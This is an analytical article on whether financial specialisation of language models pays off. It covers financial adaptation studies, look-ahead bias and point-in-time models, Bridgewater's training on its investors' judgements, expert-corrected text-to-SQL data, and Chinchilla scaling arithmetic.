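| US central bank statements, policy stance | 56.7 | 64.3 | **67.9** |
| Entity extraction | 45.0 | **76.7** | 43.0 |
| Questions on tables and text (TAT-QA) | 63.4 | 66.6 | **74.9** |
| Financial subjects in MMLU | 65.7 | 64.2 | **86.5** |
| CFA exam, harder set | 34.4 | 55.6 | **74.4** |

This is close to the best case for adaptation. Llama-Fin, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat one of the strongest general models of its time on routine labelling, and a model that small is cheap enough to run on every headline a bank receives. But labelling performance also depends on familiarity with the annotators' conventions, as small task-specific models had already shown by beating GPT-4 in 2023. Llama-Fin stayed well behind GPT-4o on financial knowledge and exams.

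Llama-Fin beat its base model on 12 of 17 financial tasks of kinds that were new to it (Ke and colleagues count 13). Its 21-point gain on the harder CFA set came almost entirely from preference alignment, since the model scored 35.6 without it. The gain is real but less general than it looks, because the preference data came from CFA study material. The test also seems to have only 90 questions, since every published score on it is a multiple of 1/90, so the gain amounts to 19 questions.

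### French, Japanese and British finance

Caillaut and colleagues adopted Salesforce's mixed training run. To collect the text, they had a large Qwen model label a sample of web pages as financial or not, trained a small classifier to copy its labels, and ran the classifier over public web crawls. Each 8B model took about 640 processor hours to train and the 70B model about 10,000, which is under 1 per cent of the processor time used for BloombergGPT.

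The clearest gains were in vocabulary and translation. The adapted Llama 8B could expand 48 per cent of English financial acronyms, up from 38 per cent and about the same as the unadapted 70B model's 47 per cent. Its score in French rose from 17 to 28 per cent. On a test with eight languages, the adapted models translated financial documents about 15 per cent better on average than the base models.

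Results on standard financial tests were much less even. The adapted Qwen 32B beat its base on 11 of 13 English tests and scored 86 per cent on the financial subjects in MMLU, compared with the base model's 80. Llama 70B beat its base on seven of the 13 tests, and Gemma 12B on five, with four ties. These results do not fit Caillaut and colleagues' conclusion that their models "consistently outperform all baselines". One of the largest gains, from 0.44 to 0.85 for Qwen on FiQA sentiment, probably also reflects the base model misinterpreting the task or the answer format.

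Okochi and colleagues wanted finance examples with written-out reasoning in Japanese, but few existed. They started from a list of topic words, such as industries and financial products, and had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b expand each into narrower topics. The same model then wrote questions on these topics, answered them with its reasoning shown, and graded the results so the team could discard weak ones. They also included topics outside finance to limit forgetting.

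On a set of Japanese financial tests, the adapted models scored higher than the official instruction-tuned versions, which are harder to beat than a raw base model. Qwen scored 71.78 against 71.04 for the official version, and gpt-oss-20b scored 72.50 against 66.93. Most of the improvement came from the financial planner's exam, which covers Japanese tax, insurance and pensions. There the gpt-oss model rose from 49.7 to 62.7 and the Qwen model from 53.4 to 60.0. Sentiment scores stayed near 92. Adaptation helped most where the questions depended on one country's rules, as one would expect if the base models had been trained on little text about them. For Qwen, however, letting the official model reason before answering added 4.5 points, several times the gain from financial training.

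### How much the extra reading contributes

Aveni reports that its instruction-tuned models beat external models of equivalent size on financial benchmarks, often by 10 percentage points or more. But it also found that continued pre-training typically improved the final models by only under 1 per cent on average, compared with instruction tuning the same base models alone.

The 10-point lead measures Aveni's whole process against other developers' models, whereas the figure under 1 per cent measures only the effect of the extra pre-training. Most of the lead must therefore come from the instruction examples, and some of it perhaps from how closely those examples resemble the tests. The size of the lead is hard to check, because Aveni chose the tests, sells the models and doesn't name the external models in its post. The smaller figure is more believable, because a company has little reason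 to understate the value of its own pre-training.

The Nomura results support the same conclusion. Compared with fine-tuning alone, continued pre-training added 1.1 points to the Qwen model's score on the financial tests and 2.9 points to gpt-oss's. On a separate test of financial conversation, it added almost nothing to Qwen's score and slightly lowered gpt-oss's. Aveni found more consistent gains on tables and on conversations with several turns. So the evidence for adaptation mostly supports fine-tuning on good examples. Continued pre-training seems worthwhile mainly where the base model lacks the knowledge, as with Japanese regulations.

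Some of the adapted models also lost earlier abilities. Dragon LLM's Qwen 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.50 on a coding test, which matters if an analyst wants the same model to write a spreadsheet macro. For two of Dragon LLM's three largest models, a language model acting as judge rated answers based on retrieved documents as somewhat less faithful to those documents than before. Caillaut and colleagues distrust that judge, with some reason, since it gave 0.20 to a terse answer that matched the reference and 1.00 to a full sentence with a different figure from the reference.

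Hayrapetyan and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can reduce a model's financial ability. They recovered some of it by merging, which blends the parameters of the adapted and original models, and by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Kakimoto and Yanagisawa, in *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents*, trained an 8B image-and-text model in three phases. Scores on each benchmark peaked at a different phase, so a developer who wants one model for every task has to accept a compromise. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) studies the same trade-off between financial and general text when a model continues training on SEC filings.

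### Reasons that hold even if a frontier model scores higher

Some firms have good reasons to use a smaller model that scores below frontier models on tests. One is the need to handle local languages and rules. In Dragon LLM's tests, Llama 70B answered in the language of the question 87 per cent of the time before adaptation and 96 per cent after. A French adviser would notice that difference more than a few points on an English exam. Frontier models are also good at French and Japanese, so this reason is strongest for firms that need a small model anyway.

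A firm can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one graphics processor, and the two 8B models from Dragon LLM are free to download from OVHaiLLM's *LLM Open Finance* collection. According to *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, open-weight models make it feasible to adapt models to the standards of finance. The CFA Institute argues that smaller finance models remain valuable for tasks that need efficient processing or where privacy and compliance are the main concern.

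A firm that hosts its own model also controls when that model changes. Suppose a bank spends six months checking that a model summarises loan applications fairly. If an outside company hosts the model, that company may update or retire the version the bank checked, and the bank then has to repeat some of the checks. A copy on the bank's own disk stays the same until the bank changes it, so an auditor can rerun last year's applications and compare the answers. The drawback, as *ASDA* (2026) points out, is that fine-tuned expertise is locked to one model, so the firm must train again when it replaces the base.

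However, an open-weight model without financial training offers the same privacy and fixed version. These are reasons to choose open weights, and they support financial training only to the extent that it makes a model of the chosen size better at the firm's work.

### Look-ahead bias

Forecasting gives a reason for specialised training that remains even as general models improve. To test whether a language model can pick stocks from the news, researchers usually run a back-test, which simulates trading on past data. For example, a researcher might collect headlines from 2015, ask the model whether each is good or bad for the company's shares over the following week, pretend to buy the "good" shares and bet against the "bad" ones, and calculate the profit from the actual prices.

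Suppose the model finished training in 2025, and one headline from 17 September 2015 praises Volkswagen's environmental record. A reader at the time would have called it good news. The next day, US regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests, and the shares lost about a third of their value over the following two trading days. The model's training data contain many articles about the scandal. If they lead it to answer "bad", the back-test records a large profit that no investor with only the headline could have made. In live trading, the model has no articles about what happens next, so this apparent skill disappears.

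Knowledge of later events can bias a model's judgment of old headlines even if it doesn't recall a particular event. Text from 2025 describes Nvidia and Amazon as great successes, which may be enough to make the model more likely to label any of their 2015 headlines "good". Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove that knowledge from its parameters. A researcher could test only on dates after training ended, but for a current model that leaves only a few months of data.

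Adapting a 2025 base model with financial text from 2014 does not remove look-ahead bias, because the base model has already been trained on text from the following decade. The clean solution is to pre-train a new model for each year of the test, using only text from before that year. Small models make this practical. Strictly, this is an argument for training small specialised models, not for adapting an existing one.

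### Models with a cut-off for every year

Eghbal Rahimikia and Felix Drinkall pre-trained the FinText models on text that included news, regulatory filings, transcripts, central bank speeches and major Wikipedia articles. The University of Manchester's *Time Machine for Business and Finance* (2024) reports 68 models and three months of pre-training. According to the FinText project page, there is one model for each year from 2007 to 2023 in each combination of two sizes and two training lengths. The larger size has only 125 million parameters.

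LeCompte, in *Streamlined, Focused AI and Stock Return Prediction*, summarises the trading test. Rahimikia and Drinkall trained the models to predict share price moves from Dow Jones Newswires articles of 2013 to 2016, and tested them on 2017 to 2023. Each morning, the portfolio bought the fifth of stocks most likely to rise and bet against the fifth least likely to. The standard measure of success is the Sharpe ratio:

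Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

Investors usually quote the Sharpe ratio per year and regard anything well above 1 as very good. With equal amounts in every stock, FinText's ratio was 3.45 and its return was 145 per cent a year before costs. After trading costs, the ratio fell to 1.50. With stocks weighted by company size, the return before costs was 37 per cent and the ratio after costs was −0.64. Much of the profit evidently came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade in quantity. In the newsletter summary *Re(Visiting) Large Language Models in Finance*, Iván reports that FinText's advantage survives transaction costs, but the size-weighted result shows that it doesn't in every portfolio.

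According to Rahimikia's abstract for a talk at the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2024), FinText did better in trading than Meta's LLaMA 1, 2 and 3, which were about 50 times its size. The result is more impressive because the LLaMA models could have benefited from look-ahead bias. But FinText differed from LLaMA in its text, design and dates all at once, so the cause of its advantage is unclear, and LLaMA at that size was not a frontier model.

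Later work suggests that strict date cutoffs in the training data matter and that financial text may not be essential. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens of general web text. A modern model wrote the instruction examples, so the researchers kept out later knowledge by limiting each example to words from its source document and a fixed list of connecting words.

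Yan and colleagues then had the models label 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. With a model whose data ended the year before each headline, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 3.20. With the 2024 model for every headline, it was 3.65. To isolate the effect of later knowledge, they fitted this equation to next-day returns:

return = company effect + day effect + β₁ s_clean + β₂ (s_biased − s_clean) + error

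Here s_clean is the label from the model with the earlier cut-off, and s_biased is the label from the 2024 model. Good, neutral and bad count as 1, 0 and −1. If the later text added nothing useful, β₂ would be about zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two labels was associated with an extra return of 0.264 per cent. So the bias is real, though the clean models kept most of their forecasting power on this task.

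In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models stronger by making them larger. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of general web text in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year. They argue that a model can now avoid the bias with very little loss of ability, but this understates the loss. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1 per cent on seven tests of common sense and general knowledge, while Google's unrestricted Gemma 3 of the same size averaged 69.2. The gap was about one point on everyday physical reasoning and 27 points on easy science questions. In the main test by Yan and colleagues, though, the point-in-time 4B model forecast returns slightly better than Gemma by the regression measure and slightly worse by Sharpe ratio.

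Researchers can also use restricted models to estimate the bias in another model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces models with cut-offs going back to 1999 and suggests comparing their forecasts with those of unrestricted models of similar size. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) instead tests whether the trading results of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 3.2 decay from one market period to another. The latest work combines adaptation with a cut-off date, as in PALM, a September 2026 method for financial language models cited in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026).

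None of these comparisons pairs a finance model with a general model of the same size, design and cut-off year, so they cannot show that FinText's results come from its financial text. Outsiders cannot easily run such a comparison with the original models because the FinText team has withdrawn them from public download while it works on replacements.

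## The case for training on one firm's own expert judgement

Mollick warned firms that their proprietary data might be less useful than they think, but BloombergGPT was a poor test of that warning because so little of its training text was private. Private data also includes more than documents. A firm's experts decide every day what matters and what to ignore, and few of those decisions become public. Some developers now argue that these decisions are the best training data, and so a model should specialise in one firm's work instead of finance as a whole.

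The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates has published the most detailed evidence for this view. Its research group, AIA Labs, trained an open-weight model on Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab. Both companies published the results in June 2026, Thinking Machines in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* and Bridgewater in its own version of the same post.

### Judgement that is hard to put into words

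The argument is that investors can all read the same news, so a return above the market's, known as alpha, has to come from judging the news better. That judgement takes years to develop, and investors who have it usually can't explain it in full. A general model cannot have learned it from public text, and a prompt can include only the part that someone has managed to write down. But investors can still decide whether a document matters without being able to state the rule they use. A firm can therefore collect these decisions and train a model to make the same ones.

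It also matters whose judgement the model learns. A small company's first sale of shares to the public is financial news, but a fund that buys small companies would want to read about it and Bridgewater's macroeconomic investors would not. Training on finance in general doesn't give a model any information about which fund is asking. One more sentence in the prompt would supply it here, so the argument for training depends on there being many judgements that such a sentence can't capture.

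On its recruitment page, *AIA Labs*, Bridgewater calls assets such as its investors' feedback irreplaceable and "a foundation no standalone AI lab can match". *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, The Decoder's report on the June study, adds that firms have a reason to keep such data private, because a frontier laboratory that receives it might build a competing product.

The research firm Forrester lists similar efforts at other companies. Thomson Reuters and the legal AI company Harvey trained models on legal material, and the insurer Travelers built one to support its underwriting. Only the Travelers model is close to Bridgewater's idea, since the other two serve a whole profession.

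### Six filtering tasks

AIA Labs chose work that its investors do every day and find easy, namely deciding which documents, and which parts of them, to read.

| Task | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Financial articles | Is the article relevant to a senior investment executive? |
| Central bank documents | Does the document signal the direction of future interest rate changes? |
| Research documents | Does the document help to answer a given investor's question? |
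| Recurring research | Is the document all boilerplate (standard repeated text), or does it also contain one-off analysis, and on which page does that analysis end? |
| Document truncation | Where does the boilerplate begin? |
| Email truncation | Where does the boilerplate begin? |

Bridgewater illustrates the first task with two Financial Times headlines. One reports that Donald Trump insists Greenland is his, and the other that US shares fell sharply after he threatened new tariffs on China. Both mix geopolitics with finance, but the investors marked only the second as relevant.

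Accuracy here means the share of documents on which a model gives the investors' answer, averaged over the six tasks. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50 per cent when the prompt only stated the task. AIA Labs compares this to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the models' performance, because three of the tasks ask for a position in a document and a random guess would almost never find it.

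The investors then wrote fuller instructions and reworded some of the questions. For news articles, they replaced the choice between relevant and irrelevant with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting (such as a small IPO), and irrelevant. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and software that searches for better prompts did not raise it further. The best frontier model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as OpenAI's GPT 5.5, reached 78.2 per cent. Bridgewater's investors expect at least 80 per cent from a system they could trust in their daily work.

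The improvement from better prompts counts against the argument about unspoken judgement, because the investors could put into words most of what the frontier models had been missing. Written instructions took the general models from about 50 per cent to the mid-70s, a much bigger gain than the 6.5 points separating GPT 5.5 from the model Bridgewater trained.

### Sending only the disputed labels to experts

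Training a model on investors' decisions requires many examples, and investors' time is expensive. AIA Labs first bought labels from outside vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on those labels did badly. When the researchers read the models' written reasoning, they found that the labels were often wrong.

Their remedy was to use a model to find the doubtful labels:

1. Train a model on the vendors' labels, mistakes included.
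2. Ask the trained model to label the same documents again.
3. Wherever its answer differs from the vendor's label, send the document to an investor, who decides.

When a model can't reproduce a label from its own training data, either the case is hard or the label is wrong, and both are worth an expert's attention. If vendors labelled 10,000 articles and the model disagreed with 1,200 of the labels, the investors would read only those 1,200 articles. (These numbers are invented, as Bridgewater doesn't report how many documents its experts reviewed.) AIA Labs used this method only on the training data and kept a separate set of documents for the final test.

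The scheme catches scattered mistakes much better than consistent ones. If the vendors' staff usually marked small IPOs as uninteresting but slipped on a few, the model would learn the usual pattern and flag the slips. If they marked nearly all small IPOs as interesting, the model would learn to do the same, and no investor would see those articles. The scheme also fails if the model has memorised its training data, because it would then agree with every wrong label. AIA Labs does not report how many errors remained.

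### Training the model

AIA Labs started from Qwen3-235B, a general open-weight model, because researchers had already studied how well it responds to fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it scored 44.8 per cent on the six tasks. The first training run used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind Fin-R1, with the documents' labels as the reference answers. This raised accuracy to 73.5 per cent, but GPT 5.5 with a good prompt was still more accurate. AIA Labs then made three changes to its training method.

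A model learns from one batch of examples at a time. AIA Labs tried training on six tasks one after another, mixing all six within every batch, and giving each batch a single task while rotating through the six. Rotation worked best, beating mixed batches by 12.1 points. The researchers don't explain why, but training on one task after another can make a model forget earlier ones, and a mixed batch may average together conflicting adjustments.

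**A cap on each token's influence.** The model's parameters change while it is still learning from answers it wrote earlier, so training gives each token in those answers a corrective weight:

weight = probability of the token now / probability when the model wrote it

A token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a weight of 4, and a few such tokens can dominate an adjustment. Clipping, the older method, can stop a token from contributing once its weight passes a limit. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that this was the main cause of poor learning in the Chinese developer MiniMax's own model. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the weight but keeps the token. With a cap of 2, the token in the example would get a weight of 2 instead of 4.

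Asymmetric clipping uses different upper and lower limits. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the lower limit is zero, so a token that has since become very unlikely under the model can lose almost all its influence, while the upper limit still prevents excessively large adjustments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that unequal limits can encourage exploration by allowing larger adjustments towards tokens that are becoming more likely. Bridgewater doesn't publish its limits, but it reports a gain of 10.1 points over the standard loss.

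**Learning from its own best version.** In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model judges how likely it would have been to write the same thing. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, when the only feedback is who won, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade every move. AIA Labs used a simpler version that gives each answer a single overall grade:

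r = reward − β × average(student log-probability − teacher log-probability)

The average runs over the tokens of the answer, and β sets the weight given to the teacher. Training then rates each answer by how far its r is above or below the group average. Suppose two answers are both correct and earn a reward of 1. The first has the same average log-probability under the teacher as under the student, so its r stays at 1. The second averages −0.5 under the student and −2.5 under the teacher, so with β at 0.1 its r falls by 0.1 × 2, to 0.8. The group average is 0.9, so the answers get ratings of +0.1 and −0.1. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from these two answers, but with the teacher term the model learns to prefer the one closer to the teacher.

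The teacher was an earlier copy of the model. Every 20 training steps, the current version became the new teacher, but only if it had achieved its best score yet on a separate set of validation examples. This approach scored 3.1 points higher than keeping the untrained Qwen as the teacher throughout. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that on-policy distillation succeeds only when the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. An earlier copy of the same model hardly fits that description, so the benefit here probably came from stability. AIA Labs also describes the penalty as a way to keep the model from drifting while it learns.

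The researchers removed each change from the full recipe, one at a time, to measure what it contributed. F1 in the table covers only the first three tasks, in which the model classifies documents.

| Training | Accuracy, six tasks | F1, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 55.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 73.5 | 89.0 |
| Full recipe | **84.7** | **93.0** |
| Full recipe without one-task batches | 72.2 | 89.0 |
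| Full recipe without CISPO | 74.6 | 90.6 |
| Full recipe without distillation | 72.4 | 87.9 |
| Full recipe with the untrained model as teacher | 81.6 | 89.4 |

Removing one-task batches, CISPO or distillation lowers the score by 12.5, 10.1 and 12.3 points respectively. These losses total about 35 points, yet the full recipe beats plain GRPO by only 11.2. Removing any one of the three leaves the model roughly level with plain GRPO. Either the changes work only in combination, or results vary a lot between training runs. It is hard to tell which, because AIA Labs gives a single figure for each setting, without a range.

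### What 84.7 per cent measures

The finished model gave the investors' answer 84.7 per cent of the time, against 78.2 per cent for GPT 5.5. Bridgewater presents this as 29.8 per cent fewer mistakes, which follows from the error rates:

- GPT 5.5: 100 − 78.2 = 21.8 per cent wrong
- Trained model: 100 − 84.7 = 15.3 per cent wrong
- Reduction: (21.8 − 15.3) / 21.8 = 29.8 per cent

That means 153 mistakes per 1,000 documents instead of 218. The trained model also costs 13.8 times less per task to run because it is smaller than the frontier models, though that figure excludes the cost of labels and training.

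Bridgewater doesn't report how many documents the test contained. If there were 1,000, chance alone could move a score near 78 per cent by about 2.6 points either way. Chance would be unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points, but it could explain why GPT 5.5 missed the 80 per cent threshold by 1.8 points.

The investors' labels also define the right answer, so a general model that spotted an important article the investors had dismissed would be marked wrong. This is reasonable if the aim is to save Bridgewater's staff some reading, but the study offers no evidence that agreeing with the investors leads to better investments. AIA Labs also doesn't report how often two of its investors agree with each other. A model's score of 84.7 per cent is close to the best anyone could expect if they agree on 90 per cent of documents, but well short of it if they agree on 99 per cent.

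Several of the tasks have little to do with investment judgement. Finding where an email's boilerplate begins, for example, takes no investing skill, although people may disagree about which line counts as the start. The table suggests that such tasks account for much of the final improvement. Between plain GRPO and the full recipe, average accuracy over all six tasks rose by 11.2 points, while F1 on the three relevance tasks rose by only 4. If accuracy on those three rose by about as much as F1, the other three tasks must have gained around 18 points each. This is a rough estimate, because accuracy and F1 can change by different amounts, but it suggests that the later training taught the model Bridgewater's conventions for marking up documents at least as much as its investors' taste. Llama-Fin and the small labelling models of 2023 had the same kind of advantage over GPT-4o and GPT-4.

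The study also doesn't separate the value of the labels from the value of a specialised model. Bridgewater fine-tuned Qwen but only prompted the frontier models, and it reports no test in which a frontier model was trained on the same labels or given a few hundred of them in its input. The result is good evidence that training on a firm's decisions can beat a well-written prompt, but much weaker evidence on whether a specialised model can beat a general one given the same labels.

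Bridgewater also relied on a general model, Qwen3-235B, which has more than four times as many parameters as BloombergGPT and could already read a central bank statement. Bridgewater concludes that the model learned taste from investors' labels, "not merely public financial text", but it didn't train a version on public financial text for comparison. It did find that cheap labels from outside vendors worked poorly, but it gives no score for them.

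Both companies gain from a favourable result, as The Decoder points out. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Thinking Machines was earning its revenue from Tinker and that Bridgewater was a customer. Bridgewater also chose which six tasks to publish. It says it got similar results on many other internal tasks, but outsiders can't check them.

### Text-to-SQL, where a program can check the answer

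A second project from the same collaboration avoids some of these problems because its answers depend much less on taste. Companies keep sales, trades and customer records in databases, and staff retrieve them with queries written in a language called SQL. In text-to-SQL, a model writes the query from a question in ordinary English. A program then runs it and checks whether the result matches that of a reference query written by a person.

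*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in full, and Bridgewater and Thinking Machines each published a summary that August. It is only partly a Bridgewater project. Bridgewater sponsored the research, and one of the four researchers, Daniel Kang, also works at AIA Labs, but all four are at the University of Illinois. The data come from BIRD, a widely used public collection of questions about databases on many subjects.

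The team first checked 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found at least one error in 61 per cent of them. One question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query filtered for more than 10. SQL experts corrected each example over two to four rounds, with a second expert checking the first one's work.

The researchers then trained Kimi K2.6, a general open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on the corrected examples. Its accuracy on a cleaned-up test of 498 questions rose by 7.2 points. Training the same model on the original BIRD examples, which were 3.8 times as numerous, lowered its accuracy by 7 points, though that run also used a revised reward, explained below. For a stricter comparison, the team trained Qwen3-235B by the same method on each set of examples. It scored 16 points higher on the same test when trained on the corrected examples, which is much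 cleaner evidence for the value of expert labels than anything in the June study. A model trained on wrong answers learns to repeat the mistakes. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a November 2026 survey, goes further and suggests that checking data carefully may now help more than building more elaborate systems around a model.

The text-to-SQL work also gives a reason to worry about the June label-cleaning scheme. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to look for errors before the experts' corrections were final. When o3 reported an error, it was right 90.6 per cent of the time, but it found only 24.5 per cent of the errors. The experts looked at every example, and if they had looked only at those o3 flagged, they would have missed about three-quarters of the mistakes. The figure could differ for the June scheme, which found doubtful labels by training a model on them.

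Next, the team corrected the reward, because a wrong query can return the right result by accident. When asked how much a customer spends on average per book order, the model averaged the prices of single books, which gave the correct figure only because each of that customer's orders contained one book. In a pilot run, 32.8 per cent of rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference query. The team added a program that tests whether the model's query and the reference query would return the same result on other data, and cut the reward by 0.2 when they wouldn't.

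The model also ignored definitions that came with the question. When told that "sodium-free" meant zero sodium, it searched for recipes with less than 5. The team began requiring it to restate each definition as a condition and check its query against that condition, with a penalty of 0.1 if it didn't. In the validation tests, the share of failures caused by ignoring a definition fell from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23. Together, the two changes to the reward added 2.8 points on the main test.

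The final model, ReViSQL-K2.6, answered 91.4 per cent of the 498 questions correctly at a cost of $0.035 per question. When it wrote 16 queries per question and took the most common result, its accuracy rose to 92.97 per cent and the cost to $0.56. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports that the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s, at roughly seven to eight times the cost.

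Thinking Machines also writes that the model exceeded the human score of 92.96 per cent, but the lead is 0.01 points, which on 498 questions is a twentieth of one question. The model's 95 per cent confidence interval, from 90.4 to 94.9, contains the human score, which comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so the data show at most that the model is about level with people. On Spider2-SQLite, a much harder test with longer queries, a Qwen3-235B model trained on the same corrected examples scored only 37 per cent, though it still outscored the rival systems the team ran.

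The project supports half of the argument for firm-level training, because expert care over the training data made a large difference on a task where the answers are checkable and general models had already trained on plenty of SQL. But the experts were enforcing the plain meaning of public questions, not one firm's private preferences. The definitions that the model ignored were already in its prompt, so the training taught it to use written instructions rather than knowledge its users couldn't put into words. People's judgement still limited the score. After reading through the model's remaining failures, the researchers blamed 69 per cent on ambiguous questions, to which the model had given a valid answer that differed from the reference.

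### Will general models catch up?

The law firm CMS, summarising a Financial Times article in *Small but mighty* (2026), reports that larger general models have often quickly overtaken models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance, but that fine-tuning for a single firm may bring a more durable advantage. Bridgewater offers some evidence for this, since GPT 5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT 5.2 on its tasks and cost 43 per cent more. However, two versions of one company's model are weak evidence of a trend, and it is not yet clear how long such a lead lasts.

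Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that if models soon learn on the job, as a new employee does, then training particular skills into them beforehand is pointless. He was writing about laboratories training general models, but the point applies equally to Bridgewater's training. The same essay cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the frontier models' recent progress to billions of dollars spent paying doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Frontier laboratories can hire investors too, and may learn from them much of what good investors have in common, but they would find it harder to learn why Bridgewater in particular doesn't care about a small IPO.

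Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (October 2026) reports that customers have trained models that beat frontier ones at financial judgement, hardware design and other tasks. Customers chose to disclose these results, and firms whose custom models did worse than a good prompt had little reason to announce it.

A firm's judgements also change, and a trained model keeps the old ones until the firm retrains it. A headline about Greenland, for example, would become highly relevant if the dispute led to a trade war. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It covers the risk that a model trained this way may just memorise its examples, and gives a minimum accuracy that a 4-billion-parameter model should reach on new questions. In four fields, including mathematics and text-to-SQL, that minimum was 9 to 51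 per cent above the untrained model's accuracy. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the training data, which is more likely in mathematics than in news.

The labels can outlast the model, though. When a better open-weight base model appears, Bridgewater can benefit from the general progress by training it on the same corrected documents plus recent ones. Even if Patel is right and models do learn on the job, somebody at Bridgewater will have to tell the model which articles it got wrong. The investors' decisions would still be valuable then, but the firm might no longer need its own training run to use them.

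## What model size, data breadth and specialisation each buy

Like other firms that start from an open-weight model, Bridgewater got size and breadth for free and paid only for specialisation. To judge whether that is usually worth the money, a firm needs to know roughly how much size, breadth and specialisation each improve a model. The closest thing to a common unit is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

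### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law takes its name from Chinchilla, a general model of 2022. It predicts a model's loss after pre-training from its size and its amount of training text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, models a language model's loss as E + A / N^α + B / D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A / N^α is the loss added by limited model size, and B / D^β is the loss added by limited text. The paper estimates the constants from about 400 training runs as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so halving the size term takes about 8 times as many parameters and halving the text term takes about 12 times as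 many tokens.

BloombergGPT's 50.6 billion parameters and 569 billion tokens give:

- Size penalty: 406.4 / (50.6 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,359 = 0.093
- Text penalty: 410.7 / (569 × 10⁹)^0.28 = 410.7 / 1,956 = 0.210
- Predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.093 + 0.210 = 1.993

The table repeats the calculation for larger models.

| Model | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | 0.093 | 0.210 | 1.993 |
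| Ten times the parameters | 0.043 | 0.210 | 1.943 |
| Twenty times the tokens | 0.093 | 0.091 | 1.874 |
| Both | 0.043 | 0.091 | 1.823 |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so the model in the last row needs 200 times as much as BloombergGPT. That is about twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

A loss of 1.993 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.6 per cent (the geometric mean over all tokens). The largest model in the table reaches 16.1 per cent, and because of E no model could pass 18.5 per cent. With 200 times the compute, the largest model therefore removes 56 per cent of the loss that training could remove. Some tokens are easy for any model and others are impossible to predict, so most of the gain has to come from the tokens in between. In a sentence about the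 invented manufacturer's revenue growth, the "per" before "cent" is easy, while the "15" requires a subtraction and a division. A small fall in average loss can therefore accompany a large improvement in arithmetic.

About 70 per cent of the predicted gain comes from the extra text. Chinchilla is itself evidence that text can matter more than size. Its developers trained it with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. It scored 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

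The formula depends only on the amount of text, but a developer can't get enough text without accepting variety. Twenty times BloombergGPT's tokens is 11.4 trillion, or 31 times all the financial text Bloomberg had collected. Even the 1.1 trillion tokens that suited Bloomberg's budget would have lowered the predicted loss only to 1.958.

### What the formula leaves out

The published constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructs part of the original data and reports that the constants fit it poorly. They also imply a different balance between model size and training text than the Chinchilla team's other methods recommended. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that rounding in the constants biases the predictions, and that models trained for an extremely long time keep learning, but more slowly than the laws predict.

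*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for the same formula fitted to C4, a public collection of web text: E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and both exponents 0.353. With these constants, the 200-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.118 instead of 0.170. Both figures are long extrapolations, because the Chinchilla team fitted its law to models of at most 16 billion parameters and the largest model in the example has 506 billion. The direction of the result is safe, but its size could easily be wrong by a third.

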